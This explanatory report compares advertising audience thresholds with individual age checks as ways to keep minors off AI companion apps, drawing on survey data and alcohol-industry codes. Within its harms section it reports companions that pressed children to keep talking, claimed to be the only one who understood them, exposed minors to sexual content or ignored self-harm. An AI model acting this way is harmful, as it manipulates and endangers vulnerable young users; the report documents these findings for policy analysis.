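# Audience Thresholds and Individual Age Checks for AI Companions

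## What are the two approaches, and why does the choice matter for AI companions?

Audience thresholds and individual age checks are two ways of keeping minors away from things that lawmakers or companies consider fit only for adults. An audience threshold allows an advert or product if adults make up at least a set share of its expected audience. Advertisers of alcohol and gambling often work under such rules. An individual age check requires a service to establish whether each user is an adult. Lawmakers have increasingly chosen individual checks for AI companions, which are chatbots that people talk to as friends, partners or confidants.

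Under an audience threshold, the advertiser or company estimates who is likely to turn up and applies a single answer to everyone. If the rule requires 75% of a programme's viewers to be adults and 80% are, the advert runs, and the 20% who are minors see it lawfully. An individual check assesses each user separately, so the answer can differ from one user to the next, and a minor gets in only if the check makes a mistake or the minor finds a way around it.

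The choice is harder for AI companions than for adverts. A television advert lasts thirty seconds, and the broadcaster cannot know who is in the room. A companion app talks with one account holder, sometimes for months, and its operator could in principle ask that person for proof of age at any point. This makes an individual check more practical than for a billboard. It also makes wrongly admitting an underage user more serious, since that user may go on to have hundreds of conversations.

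### What counts as an AI companion

An AI companion is a chatbot that gives human-like replies and can sustain a personal relationship with a user over many conversations. Character.AI, Replika and Nomi are well-known examples. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a think-tank study of young people in the UK, lists human-like avatars, customisable personalities and long-term memory as common features. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) distinguishes companions from task-focused assistants by purpose. People use a companion as a friend, mentor, romantic partner or listener, and so come to confide in the system itself and grow attached to it.

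General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini are a separate category, at least in principle. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sorted chatbots by how their makers market them. Those sold as a source of friendship, emotional support or romance counted as companions, and those sold for tasks, information or study counted as assistants.

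The marketing test is easy to apply but a poor guide to what children do. Half of the Australian children who had used an assistant had used it for at least one personal or social purpose, such as getting health advice or hanging out, compared with 45% of those who had used a companion app. Herbert and colleagues suggest that some children may not have wanted to admit to such uses, or that the survey missed some of these uses, and they warn that the companion figures are based on few children.

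The kind of personal use did differ. Assistant users more often sought personal advice (46%, against 28% of companion users), while companion users more often role-played, flirted or chatted about their interests (43%, against 28% of assistant users). About the same share of each group talked about their feelings.

Children also tend not to talk to an assistant about personal things right away. Of those who had talked to ChatGPT about personal things, 9% did so from the first session, 34% began after using it a few times, and 35% began after using it "lots of times". A rule that sorts products at launch, or a single age check at sign-up, may therefore come well before the relationship it is supposed to govern begins.

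### The vocabulary

Age assurance covers any method of establishing whether a particular user is above or below a given age. Age verification relies on an authoritative record, such as an identity document or a bank's data. Age estimation uses a physical feature, usually the face. Age inference uses behaviour, such as writing style or account activity, often without the user noticing. With self-declaration, the user states an age or birth date and nobody checks it.

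Two measures of success are minor share, the percentage of an app's users who are under the age limit, and minor reach, the percentage of all minors in an area who use the app. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 1,000 are minors. A companion app has 500 users there, 50 of them minors, so its minor share is 10% and its minor reach is 5%.

Suppose first that the law sets an audience threshold of 75% adults. The app's users are 90% adult, so it passes, and all 50 minors keep using it. Their continued use is leakage, which means any access or exposure minors still have while a rule is in force, whether the rule permits it or fails to stop it.

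Now suppose the law requires an individual check instead, with a false accept rate (the share of minors it passes as adults) of 8% and a false reject rate (the share of adults it treats as minors) of 4%. Then 4 of the 50 minors get in, and 18 of the 450 adults are shut out. Leakage is at least 4, and higher if some minors borrow an older sibling's account, because the false accept rate covers only minors who take the check as themselves.

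If the app then becomes ten times as popular with both groups, 500 of the town's 1,000 minors use it. The minor share is still 10%, so the threshold is still met.

### How many minors use companions

eSafety's survey is the most useful starting point, because it separated companion apps from assistants. Between 2 February and 4 March 2026 the researchers questioned 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* gives the combined result: 79% had used an assistant or a companion at some time. Only 8% had used a companion, which would be around 200,000 children nationally, and 5% had used Character.AI. Of the children who had used either kind of tool, 54% had done so for what eSafety calls companion-type purposes. That works out at about 43% of all children surveyed, or five times the share who had ever opened a companion app.

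These figures are decent but have known weaknesses. The children came from an online panel, through their parents, and were not a random sample, though quotas and weights were used to match the population. Herbert and colleagues also note that children may under-report companion use if they are hiding it from a parent. There is some reason to think they do, since only 43% of the parents whose child had used a companion knew about it.

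American and British surveys give figures for AI companion use from 6% to 77%, mostly because they ask different questions. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), from the American children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, is the source of the often-repeated finding that 72% of US teenagers had used AI companions. It counted ChatGPT or Claude if teenagers used them as companions. The newest American survey, in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), combined chatbots and companions and asked about use in free time, whether or not that use was personal.

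Surveys with narrower questions find much lower numbers. In a Pew Research Center survey that asked US teenagers about services by name, 9% used Character.AI, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. A later Pew report, *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), found that 12% had got emotional support from chatbots. In Britain, *Children's Online Experiences* (2026), from the communications regulator Ofcom, counted children who had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend".

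| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert and colleagues | Australia, 10–17 | Companion apps only | 8% ever; 4% in the past four weeks |
| eSafety (same survey) | Australia, 10–17 | Any assistant or companion | 79% ever |
| Engadget (Pew survey) | US teenagers | Character.AI | 9% ever |
| Pew Research Center | US, 13–17 | Casual conversation with a chatbot | 16% ever |
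| Common Sense Media | US, 13–17 | Companions, including general chatbots used as such | 72% ever; 52% a few times a month or more |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | US, 9–17 | Any AI chatbot or companion, in free time | 65% ever (teens 77%); 47% of teens at least weekly |
| Ofcom | UK, 8–17 | AI as someone to talk to or as a friend | 11% of AI users, about 6% of all |

The figures also depend on the period and the group they cover. "Ever" includes children who tried an app once out of curiosity, which is why the Australian companion figure halves, from 8% to 4%, when the question is limited to the past four weeks. Ofcom's 11% is a share of the 56% of children who use AI at all, or about 6% of all children, although its own summary, *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), gives 11% as a share of all 8- to 17-year-olds.

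A Gallup survey from November 2026 has a larger sample but fits the question less well, because many of its respondents, who were aged 15 to 22, were adults. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% of the more than 16,000 people surveyed in 16 countries had used AI as a companion.

The best estimate is that about one child in ten has tried a dedicated companion app and fewer use one regularly. The estimate for companionship from any chatbot is several times higher and depends heavily on whether asking for advice counts.

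The average also doesn't show which children are more likely to use companion apps. Among Australian children with a diagnosed mental health condition, 17% had used one. Among sexually diverse teenagers, the figure was 27%, compared with 8% of their straight peers, though only 96 sexually diverse teenagers took part. The Decoder's *Vulnerable kids are nearly three times more likely to use companion AI* covers a survey by the charity Internet Matters that found a similar pattern among children with special educational needs or health challenges. An audience threshold counts all minors equally, including those at particular risk.

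### Harms and benefits

Among the concerns about AI companions, sexual content has the firmest evidence about the products. In October 2025 eSafety served legal notices requiring Chai, Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi to describe their safeguards over the previous three months. All four relied on app store ratings, users' self-declared ages, or both. Chub AI and Nomi did not check both user inputs and model outputs for material such as pornography across all their models, and Chai did not check all outputs. Character.AI confirmed 3,164 user reports about pornography worldwide in that period. The companies supplied these answers themselves, so there is little reason to doubt that the safeguards were missing, but the answers do not show how many minors saw such material.

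The only evidence on this is what children recall. Among the Australian teenagers who had used any assistant or companion, 7% reported receiving nude or sexual images or taking part in sexual chat. Herbert and colleagues could not tell whether the teenagers had asked for it, and the figure combines ChatGPT users with companion users. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, 17% of chatbot users said a chatbot had shown or told them something that was not OK or not meant for their age. Only a third of those told a trusted adult, so complaints will understate the problem.

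Self-harm is rarer and far more serious, and surveys of a thousand or two children are the wrong way to measure it. The eSafety notices again give the clearest evidence: Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to help when self-harm came up in their messages, while Character.AI reported that it did. Beyond that, the evidence is mostly individual cases. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes the best-known one, in which a Florida mother alleged that her 14-year-old son had become deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot before his death by suicide. The case settled in January 2026, which does not establish whether the chatbot caused the death. Such cases show that the harm is possible and grave, but not how common it is.

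Evidence on dependence is plentiful but hard to interpret. In the Australian survey, 8% of users said a chatbot had tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop, and 5% said one had suggested it was the only one that understood them. Common Sense Media found that 42% of children who use AI daily would find a month without it hard, but that figure includes homework help as well as company. Among daily users, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than monthly or never. Gallup found a similar link between loneliness and companion use. Both sets of researchers say they cannot tell from their data whether chatbots make children lonely or lonely children seek out chatbots.

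Namvarpour and colleagues come closer to showing how attachment develops. They analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers, though nobody verified the writers' ages. Users said the companions gave them comfort and a place to rehearse difficult conversations, but they also described guilt, grief and trouble leaving, even though they knew the companion was artificial. The study is good evidence of what dependence looks like, but it can't show how common dependence is because the researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse.

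The evidence of benefits is also self-reported. Of the Australian children who had used an assistant or companion, 85% said it had made them feel something positive at least some of the time. The most common feeling was being informed, but 45% had felt liked, valued or accepted. One in ten said that wanting to talk without being judged was a reason they used these tools. Autonomy cites early research suggesting that companions can offer cheap, accessible support and may ease loneliness. None of the surveys followed children over time or compared them with similar children who had not used these tools, so it is unclear whether the comfort lasts.

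Some of the children with the most to gain from chatbots are also more likely to report bad experiences with them. Children with a disability were more likely than others to say that a chatbot had made them feel liked, valued or accepted (51% against 44%), but also more likely to say that one had made them feel something negative (54% against 45%).

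## How do audience thresholds work in alcohol and gambling advertising?

Before buying space, an advertiser's media buyer checks whether it meets the audience threshold by looking up who watched, read or visited in recent months and estimating what share were adults. In the United States, the required share for beer and spirits is 73.8%, with adults defined as people aged 21 or over, the legal drinking age. The alcohol industry sets this figure in voluntary codes, and it was originally much lower.

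### From 50% to 73.8%

In the 1990s the alcohol codes required only half of an advert's audience to be 21 or over. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices advertising, objected in 1999 that the codes at times allowed alcohol adverts where up to half the audience was children and youth (FTC, 2008). Companies also broke even this rule fairly often.

By 2002, alcohol companies had mostly stopped breaking the audience rule. The FTC ordered nine of them to hand over marketing records, and its *Alcohol Marketing and Advertising* (2003) found 99% compliance. The report still concluded that the rule let adverts reach "a substantial youth audience". Some companies evidently agreed, since five kept lists of places where they would not advertise, including MTV, wrestling shows and *Dawson's Creek*, and a sixth already required a 70% adult audience. The industry then committed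 to a 70% minimum for all companies, starting in 2004.

The 70% threshold came from census data, not from a judgment about how many young viewers were too many. According to the FTC's *Self-Regulation in the Alcohol Industry* (2014), it was the share of Americans aged 21 or over in the 2000 census. Each later rise has followed a new census. In May 2011 the beer, wine and spirits associations all moved to 71.6%, the share in the 2010 census.

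The 2020 census briefly left the alcohol industry with inconsistent thresholds. Brewers adopted 73.6% in July 2022, winemakers chose 73.7%, and distillers settled on 73.8% in May 2023, according to Advertising Law Updates' *DISCUS Raises Adult Demographic Placement Standard to 73.8%*. The winemakers apparently left 71.6% in their separate digital guidelines. The brewers later moved to 73.8%, which Brewbound's *BI Updates Advertising Code, Including Social Media Content Compliance Language* attributed to updated census data. Saunders (2026), writing in *The Ad Code* as counsel for the Beer Institute, the brewers' trade association, confirmed that 73.8% is still the beer standard.

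Under a threshold taken from the census, an advert may run if under-21s make up no larger a share of its audience than of the population. The old 50% rule allowed them to be half the audience when they were 30% of the population, or about 1.7 times their share. Today's limit is 26.2%, equal to their share of the population. The law firm Davis+Gilbert, in *New Age Targeting Requirements for Beer Advertising* (2022), described the aim as keeping adverts away from audiences that were "disproportionately young".

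The threshold therefore is not based on how much alcohol advertising harms teenagers. It has risen because Americans are getting older, and a baby boom would lower it. The increases also require few changes to ad placements. The FTC calculated that if the 71.6% threshold had applied in the first half of 2011, the companies would have had to move only about 1.7% of their placements, over half of them in radio.

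### How a buyer makes the decision

The most detailed instructions are in the *Code of Responsible Practices for Beverage Alcohol Advertising and Marketing* (2025) from the Distilled Spirits Council of the United States (DISCUS), the distillers' trade association.

Suppose a whisky brand wants to advertise on a sports news website. Its ad buyer averages the site's latest three months of audience figures from a measurement company such as comScore, which covers visitors aged 2 and over. If adults made up 70%, 75% and 78% of visitors in three equally busy months, the average is 74.3%, so the advert can run even though one month fell short. Each brand must use one main measurement company, and may use another only for sites the main one doesn't cover, so the buyer can't pick whichever company reports the highest share of adults.

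Other media follow the same pattern with different data:

| Medium | Data the buyer consults | Period | If nobody measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | Viewers aged 2 and over, by programme or, failing that, time slot | Last two quarters | For new programmes, data on similar programmes or time slots |
| Radio | Listeners by time of day | Last two quarters | The station's own data, or data on comparable stations |
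| Magazines | Readers aged 12 and over or, failing that, 18 and over | Latest published data | An independent survey of at least 300 subscribers, if the title is for general circulation |
| Newspapers | Readers, from a recognised measurement company | Latest rating period | The publisher's data, or data on similar papers |
| Websites | Visitors aged 2 and over | Latest three-month average | An independent survey of visitors, or adverts shown only to registered users aged 21 or over |

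The advertiser needs only a "reasonable expectation" that enough of the audience will be adults. It audits its purchases twice a year, and if the past data were good but the actual audience turns out younger, it has to correct future purchases. The FTC accepted that some misses are inevitable, especially on small radio stations, where surveys sample few listeners and the measured ages vary from one survey to the next. It suggested that companies set a higher threshold when buying ads on these stations.

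The census share counts everybody, babies included, but magazine data start at 12 or even 18. In 2014 radio data also started at 12 outside the largest markets. Leaving out younger children raises the measured adult share of any audience that includes them, so the rule is looser in these media than its census origin suggests. A magazine whose measured readers are 73.8% adult passes, even though those readers are younger than the American population aged 12 and over. The FTC asked companies to use radio figures that start at 6 wherever they existed.

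Audience data are least reliable for downloadable apps, because they identify the person who downloaded the app, who may not be the person using it. DISCUS tells advertisers not to rely on the percentage alone for these apps. In the 2023 edition of its code, it asked them to review an app's content before advertising on it and at least every 90 days while the advert runs, and to avoid apps that appeal mainly to people under 21. Advertisers can review apps by hand, with software, or with lists of approved and excluded apps. Podcasts need the same review unless a listener survey has established the audience's ages.

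Advertisers also don't have to meet the percentage threshold if a platform can limit an advert to users it has recorded as 21 or over. This option appeared in the distillers' digital guidelines in 2023, and by 2025 DISCUS had written it into the main placement rule. If advertisers buy their own age data for targeting, the supplier should check the ages against at least one other dataset and refresh them, for example every 30 days. So even in advertising, the industry now accepts selecting individual users by recorded age as an alternative wherever the technology allows it, although those ages are often just what users typed in when they registered.

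### The British rule, and gambling

In Britain, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) bars alcohol adverts from non-broadcast media, including websites and social media, where more than 25% of the audience is under 18. On television, alcohol adverts can't run in or next to programmes made for under-18s or likely to appeal particularly to them, and children's channels can't carry them at all.

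The British 25% threshold counts people under 18, while the American 26.2% threshold counts people under 21. If 25% of a British website's audience is under 18 and another 5% is aged 18 to 20, then 30% is under 21, and the site would fail the American test. The American rule is therefore usually stricter, though Britain has less reason to count 18- to 20-year-olds, who can legally buy alcohol there.

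The ASA says its rules are meant to limit how many alcohol adverts children see, and that stopping children from ever seeing one would require restrictions disproportionate to the evidence of harm. It still expects online advertisers to go beyond the cap by using age and interest targeting to keep adverts away from children, including on sites with mixed audiences.

In the United States, the alcohol figure is at most a model for gambling and cannabis advertisers. In advice to clients in 2022, the law firm Davis+Gilbert suggested that advertisers of sports betting, marijuana and e-cigarettes consider adopting the new beer figure, but warned that the rules in those industries vary widely and may be stricter. Following that advice would not by itself satisfy any gambling or cannabis law.

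Copying the 73.8% threshold to a product with a different age limit can also go wrong, because 73.8% is the share of Americans who are 21 or over. The share who are 18 or over is higher, so the equivalent threshold for a bet that 18-year-olds can legally place would be higher too. A bookmaker that required only 73.8% of its audience to be 18 or over could advertise to audiences with a larger share of minors than the country as a whole.

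### Rules on what the advert can show

As the FTC noted, minors are present nearly everywhere adverts appear, so the codes also restrict content. An advert breaches the DISCUS code if it has "special attractiveness" to people under 21 beyond its general attractiveness to adults. Using cartoon characters, Santa Claus or the Easter Bunny can breach this rule. Under the Beer Institute's *Advertising and Marketing Code* (2015), brewers also had to consider music, language, gestures and celebrities. Both codes require hired models to be at least 25.

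Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) similarly bars alcohol adverts that are likely to appeal strongly to under-18s, especially through youth culture, and people who are or look under 25 can't play a significant role in them. It ruled against the brand Litty Liquor over Instagram posts featuring the rapper ArrDee, who was under 25.

Like the audience threshold, the American content test is relative, so an advert passes if 16-year-olds like it as much as 30-year-olds do. Separating appeal to adults from appeal to minors is hardest just above the age limit, as the FTC found when Congress asked it to look at sweet, flavoured malt drinks. The companies had generally tested the drinks and adverts on people aged 21 to 29, and the agency found no evidence that they were targeting minors. But it warned that adverts aimed at 21-year-olds may also appeal to people a little younger, and that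 the sweet taste probably would. The number of teenagers who drank the products was unknown because no reliable survey covered which brands they drank.

### Why the industry writes its own rules

American regulators left this to the industry mainly because of free-speech law. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects advertising, so a law restricting where truthful adverts for a legal product can run would face a serious challenge in court. The FTC cited "significant constitutional issues" in 2003 when it recommended better self-regulation, and it gave the same reason in 2014. It also argued that self-regulation saves public money and can change faster than government rules.

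DISCUS describes its code as stricter than anything the government could require under the First Amendment. That is plausible for some provisions, but a trade body is not a neutral judge of its own code. Saunders says openly that the brewers also want "to avoid unnecessary laws or rules".

The drawback is weak enforcement. The codes don't have the force of law, though according to Davis+Gilbert the FTC has taken action over especially serious breaches. Otherwise the system relies on complaints. At DISCUS, a board drawn from member companies reviews complaints and can urge an advertiser to change or withdraw an advert.

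The FTC reported that the board considered 20 complaints between 2009 and 2012, eight about members and twelve about other companies. It found violations in three of the eight and ten of the twelve. Every member found in breach agreed to act, as did 90% of the non-members found in breach. The brewers' review board heard one case in the same period and the winemakers' board heard none. So few complaints might mean that there was little to complain about, or that hardly anyone knew where to complain.

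### When the brewer and the user are in dialogue

The part of the alcohol codes most relevant to chatbots is a digital rule that the Beer Institute added in February 2011. As the FTC described it, brewers had to confirm that an individual user was old enough to drink when they were in dialogue with that user. For ads without dialogue, such as a banner on a news site, meeting the audience-share threshold was enough.

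The Beer Institute's 2015 code required an age check for adverts in digital media where "there is a dialogue between a user and a Brewer". Before seeing the advert or communicating with the brewer, users had to confirm that they were of legal drinking age by giving a full birth date or taking some other active step. Alternatively, the brewer could restrict the site to users who had registered as old enough. The same condition applied to anything a user could download and keep using without going back to the brewer's site.

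The Beer Institute (2026) has since revised its audience-targeting language, so the 2015 text is better evidence of the rule's original form than of its current one. The distillers' 2025 code, from DISCUS, has a very similar rule. It defines direct interaction as two-way communication between a user and an advertiser on a digital medium the advertiser controls, such as a reply to a user's message. Users must give a full date of birth before any direct interaction, and the advertiser should turn away anyone under 21 from its website.

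The distinction makes practical sense because a company's reply to a message is meant for one person. If a 15-year-old messages a brewery, the reply goes to a minor even if 80% of the brewery's other followers are adults.

A companion app is in dialogue with its user from the first message. By the alcohol industry's own distinction, it would therefore need to check each user's age, and an adult majority among its users wouldn't be enough. That distinction carries some weight because brewers and distillers had an obvious commercial interest in the more permissive test. But the precedent is limited because it is a voluntary rule about marketing, whereas a companion app's conversation is the product itself.

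The industry also chose a weak check, self-declaration, which fails whenever a user lies. In surveys the FTC cited, as many as half of teenagers admitted lying about their age online to get into a website or service. About 13% of the 461 brand websites that the companies ran in 2011 asked visitors only to tick a box, not to enter a birth date. One company found that its age check turned away about 38% of visitors to a popular brand's website, and another reported that 33% of visitors to a mobile page did not get past the check. So the checks stop some people, but these figures don't show how many minors entered an earlier birth year.

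The FTC also considered whether an outside company should verify users' ages. It recommended verification before anyone bought alcohol online, and called it best practice for people who had registered to receive further communications from a company. It was sceptical about verifying people who only wanted to look at a brand's website, because adults would have to give up more personal data to see adverts that interested them. Someone using an AI companion is much closer to a person who has signed up for regular contact than to one looking at a beer website.

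## How many minors do advertising thresholds let through?

Most of the alcohol adverts that minors see on American television run where the industry's rules allow them. On cable television in the late 2010s, adverts that met the industry's audience threshold produced about 98% of under-21s' exposure.

Advertisers can reduce the 2% of leakage by following the rule more carefully, but reducing the other 98% requires a stricter threshold or another kind of rule.

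Most of the studies count impressions. An impression is one person seeing one advert once, so a teenager who sees the same beer advert ten times counts as ten impressions. Impressions measure how much advertising minors see, but not what share of minors see it. Surveys come closer to measuring that share, though they depend on what children remember.

### What 14 companies reported

For its 2014 report, the FTC ordered 14 companies, which sold about 79% of American suppliers' alcohol by volume, to state the audience of every advert they had placed in the first half of 2011. The agency found that 93.1% of placements met the threshold at the time, which was 70% adults. The failures were concentrated in media with small audiences, such as local radio, so compliant placements produced 97.3% of impressions. Even so, 14.6% of the total audience was under 21.

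The agency did not say how many of the underage impressions came from compliant placements, but its figures imply that more than four-fifths did. Placements that missed the threshold produced 2.7% of all impressions. Even if all of those impressions had reached people under 21, these placements would account for less than a fifth of underage impressions. If a more realistic 40% had, they would account for about 7%.

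| Medium | Placements that met the 70% threshold | Under-21s' share of the total audience |
|---|---|---|
| National television | 94.6% | 15.3% |
| Local television | 98.0% | 12.1% |
| Radio, listeners counted from age 6 | 91.2% | 15.6% |
| Radio, listeners counted from age 12 | 92.9% | 10.8% |
| Magazines | 99.4% | 11.8% |
| Newspapers | 100% | 4.4% |
| Websites without an age check | 99.5% | 15.5% |

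Compliance with the threshold is a poor measure of exposure, most clearly on websites. Nearly every placement there met the threshold, but those adverts made about 11.5 billion impressions in six months, roughly 1.8 billion of them to people under 21.

Large general-audience services can pass. In the same report, about 76% of Facebook's audience, 78% of YouTube's and 79% of Twitter's were 21 or over, so all three would meet even today's 73.8% threshold. A service can have millions of underage users and still pass if it has enough adults.

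The threshold also had little influence on most purchases. Under-21s could make up 30% of an audience, but on average they made up about 15%. Little had changed since 2005, when 92.5% of placements complied and adults were just over 85% of the audience. Under-21s made up a larger share of the audience for adverts aimed at particular ethnic groups, averaging 18.6% for those aimed at African Americans and 18.9% for those aimed at Hispanic Americans.

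### Cable television

Most of the rule-breaking happened on cable. Abt Global's *Youth Exposed Hundreds of Millions of Times To Noncompliant Alcohol Ads* (2020) summarises the research company's study with Boston University. Between 2017 and 2019, Americans aged 2 to 20 saw alcohol adverts on cable nearly 27 billion times. About 2% of those exposures (565 million) came from programmes where under-21s made up more than 28.4% of viewers. Full compliance with that limit would still have left more than 26 billion exposures.

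The period is probably closer to two years than three, since *Too young to pour* (2025), a review of research on underage drinking, gives 28.5 billion exposures for 2017 and 2018 alone. It puts the non-compliant share at 2.3%, so the two sources agree on that share, which is what matters here.

*Alcohol Advertising Compliance on Cable Television, April-June (Q2) 2017* (Ross, Henehan and colleagues, 2018) reports that non-compliant exposure fell by 59% between two consecutive years, from 1.32 billion impressions to 0.54 billion. Total youth exposure fell by only 8%, from 16.7 billion to 15.4 billion. There are roughly 80 million Americans aged 2 to 20, so in the second year they saw an average of about 190 alcohol adverts each, of which about seven broke the rule.

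Pearson's *Trends in Youth Exposure to Alcohol Advertising on Cable Television* summarises a study covering 2013 to 2018, in which exposure fell among people aged 12 to 20 but rose among those aged 2 to 11, even as compliance approached 100%. The researchers suspected that the young children were watching with their parents. They suggested a separate limit for each age group, since a single limit for all under-21s can't distinguish a programme watched by toddlers from one watched by 17-year-olds.

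*Harmful Marketing* (2025), a review article, cites the same study as evidence that alcohol adverts were appearing more often on programmes with too many young viewers. Pearson's account is more plausible, because the other cable reports also show non-compliance falling after 2015. All of these studies use Nielsen ratings, which rely on households to record who is watching. Parents who forget to record a child lower the count, and viewers who leave the room during the adverts raise it.

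### Local audiences and the 15% proposal

A programme can meet the threshold nationally but fail to meet it in a particular city. *Youth Exposure to Alcohol Advertising on Television* (Jernigan, Ross and colleagues, 2013) examined 196,494 alcohol adverts shown in 25 large local markets in 2010. For 23.7% of the adverts, more than 30% of the local audience was aged 2 to 20. The share of such adverts ranged from 16.3% in Washington, DC to 31.5% in Houston.

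That is far more than the 5.4% of national television placements that missed the threshold in the FTC's figures, mainly because the researchers chose the 40 programmes with the most young viewers in four categories. Their result does not describe television as a whole, but it does show that local audiences can be younger than the national average.

In 2003 the National Research Council and Institute of Medicine, which advise the US government on science and health, proposed that the industry move towards a 15% limit on young viewers. Jernigan and colleagues also tested this stricter limit, counting viewers aged 12 to 20 as a share of everyone aged 12 or over, and found that 35.4% of the adverts exceeded it.

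The industry's 30% limit counts everyone under 21, while the 15% proposal leaves out small children, so the two percentages can't be compared directly. Suppose 100 people watch a late-night comedy, 25 of them aged 12 to 20 and none younger. The programme passes the 30% limit because under-21s make up 25% of its audience, but it fails the 15% limit. Because the industry's rule includes small children in its count, it allows more teenagers when no small children are watching.

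In the markets that the study lists, people aged 12 to 20 made up 11% to 14% of the population. A 15% limit is close to that share, so, like the industry's rule, it mainly bars advertising to audiences in which young people are over-represented.

Removing every advert above the 30% limit would have cut exposure among 12- to 20-year-olds on these programmes by 33.3%, and a 15% limit would have cut it by 54.4%. The stricter limit would have barred another 12% of the adverts and removed another 21% of the youth exposure, which is fairly efficient. But nearly half the exposure on these programmes, which were chosen for their young audiences, would have remained.

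Those estimates also assume that the companies would not advertise elsewhere, which is unlikely. A brand that wants to reach a fixed number of adults will buy other space, and some minors will see those adverts too. An audience that is 35% minors has 54 minors for every 100 adults, and one that is 10% minors has 11, so moving an advert from the first to the second removes about four-fifths of the underage exposure. Moving it from a 31% audience to a 29% audience, which is enough to satisfy a 30% limit, only lowers the number of minors per 100 adults from 45 to 41.

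### No-buy lists and safety margins

Advertisers have two main tools for avoiding breaches. A no-buy list names programmes, channels or times of day where a company will not advertise, regardless of the latest forecast. A safety margin is a threshold that a company sets above the official one when it buys space.

Ross, Brewer and Jernigan (2016), in *The Potential Impact of a “No-Buy” List on Youth Exposure*, designed a list using Nielsen data on all American television alcohol adverts from 2005 to 2012. It had three criteria:

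- **Past breaches:** avoid programmes that have already broken the placement rule.
- **Risky times:** avoid times of day on particular channels that attract many young viewers.
- **Small audiences:** avoid programmes with few adult viewers, whose audience figures are less reliable.

By one estimate, consistent use of the criteria would eliminate most non-compliant exposure on cable, which produced 96% of the more than 15 billion non-compliant exposures in the period.

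The 2018 report by Ross and colleagues tested the same criteria on newer data, defining a small audience as fewer than about one million adult viewers. Programmes with a breach in the previous year accounted for 70% of non-compliant exposure, risky times for another 22.8%, and small audiences for the remaining 7.2%. Every breach in the two years therefore met at least one criterion that an advertiser could have checked in advance.

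A list that catches every breach may also block adverts that would have complied, and the report does not give the size of this loss. Ross argued that it would be small, telling Boston University's Chedekel in *‘No-Buy’ Lists Could Cut Kids’ Exposure to Alcohol Ads* that few programmes cause problems and advertisers would still have many others to choose from. The concentration of breaches supports this, as 25 brands produced 71% of non-compliant exposure in the Abt Global study.

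Having a no-buy list does not guarantee compliance. In the FTC's 2014 report, 11 of the 14 companies already used no-buy lists or similar safeguards, but 11.1% of youth exposure on cable was still non-compliant in the third quarter of 2015.

A safety margin allows for forecasting error. If a radio station's measured audience swings between 70% and 78% adult, a buyer who requires a forecast of 73.8% will often miss the threshold when the advert runs, while one who requires 80% seldom will. The FTC used this reasoning in its advice on small radio stations, which covered any medium where small samples kept a brand's compliance below 90%. Like a no-buy list, a margin also removes some permitted exposure, because adverts with forecasts between 73.8% and 80% no longer run.

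Neither tool changes the main result. If every company had used both perfectly, most of the 27 billion exposures would still have happened.

### British evidence on television

British children see far fewer alcohol and gambling adverts on television than they used to. ASA's *Children’s exposure to age-restricted TV ads* covers children aged 4 to 15. British television rules restrict alcohol adverts and most gambling adverts by programme, and set no percentage limit.

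| Adverts on British television | Seen per child per week, 2010 | Seen per child per week, 2023 | Child's exposure as a share of an adult's, 2010 | Child's exposure as a share of an adult's, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All products | 226.7 | 58.2 | 60.9% | 22.0% |
| Alcohol | 3.2 | 0.7 | 39.9% | 16.4% |
| Gambling | 3.0 | 1.8 | 36.0% | 15.4% |

Most of the fall came from children watching less television rather than from advertising rules. Their broadcast viewing dropped from 17.6 hours a week in 2010 to 4.1 hours in 2023, so they saw fewer adverts of every kind. Alcohol's share of the adverts they saw barely changed, while gambling's rose from an average of under 2% between 2010 and 2017 to 3.1% in 2023.

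Comparing children's exposure with adults' gives a better measure of the rules' effect. In 2023 a child saw 22 television adverts for every 100 an adult saw, but only 16 alcohol adverts and 15 gambling adverts per 100. The rules and advertisers' own choice of programmes therefore seem to cut children's relative exposure by between a quarter and a third. This modest effect looks larger than it is because the figure for all products includes adverts aimed at children, such as those for toys.

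*Estimated Exposure to Televised Alcohol Advertisements Among Children and Adolescents* (2025) found no alcohol adverts on China's children's channels, but concluded that children were still likely to see them on general channels. Rules that cover only children's programmes do little to reduce that exposure.

### British evidence online

The evidence on digital advertising is more limited. According to SBC News' *ASA sees improved online ad protections for child audiences* (2023), the ASA spent a week monitoring the phones and tablets of 97 children, who received 11,424 adverts. Of these, 435 (3.8%), or about four or five per child, were for alcohol, gambling or other age-restricted products. Only 37 were for gambling, according to Focus Gaming News' *UK advertising watchdog sees improvements in age controls*. The panel was small, and the totals do not separate adverts that broke the rules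 from those that complied. The ASA later reported improvement after contacting advertisers, but said that age verification still needed work.

Surveys suggest that some gambling promotion reaches most British teenagers. *Recall of gambling advertising or promotions* (2025), a survey of 11- to 17-year-olds by Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, found that 79% had at some point seen or heard gambling adverts or promotions. An October and November 2025 survey for the charity GambleAware found 66% in the same age group, though its online sample under-represented low-income children.

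Recall is a poor measure of leakage, because a teenager may count a betting logo on a football shirt or a lottery poster, but it captures promotion that audience data miss. In the Gambling Commission survey, weekly exposure was 49% on social media and 43% on television. *Gambling Commission Survey Finds More Pupils See Influencer Ads* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that more pupils in the 2026 survey had seen influencers advertise gambling.

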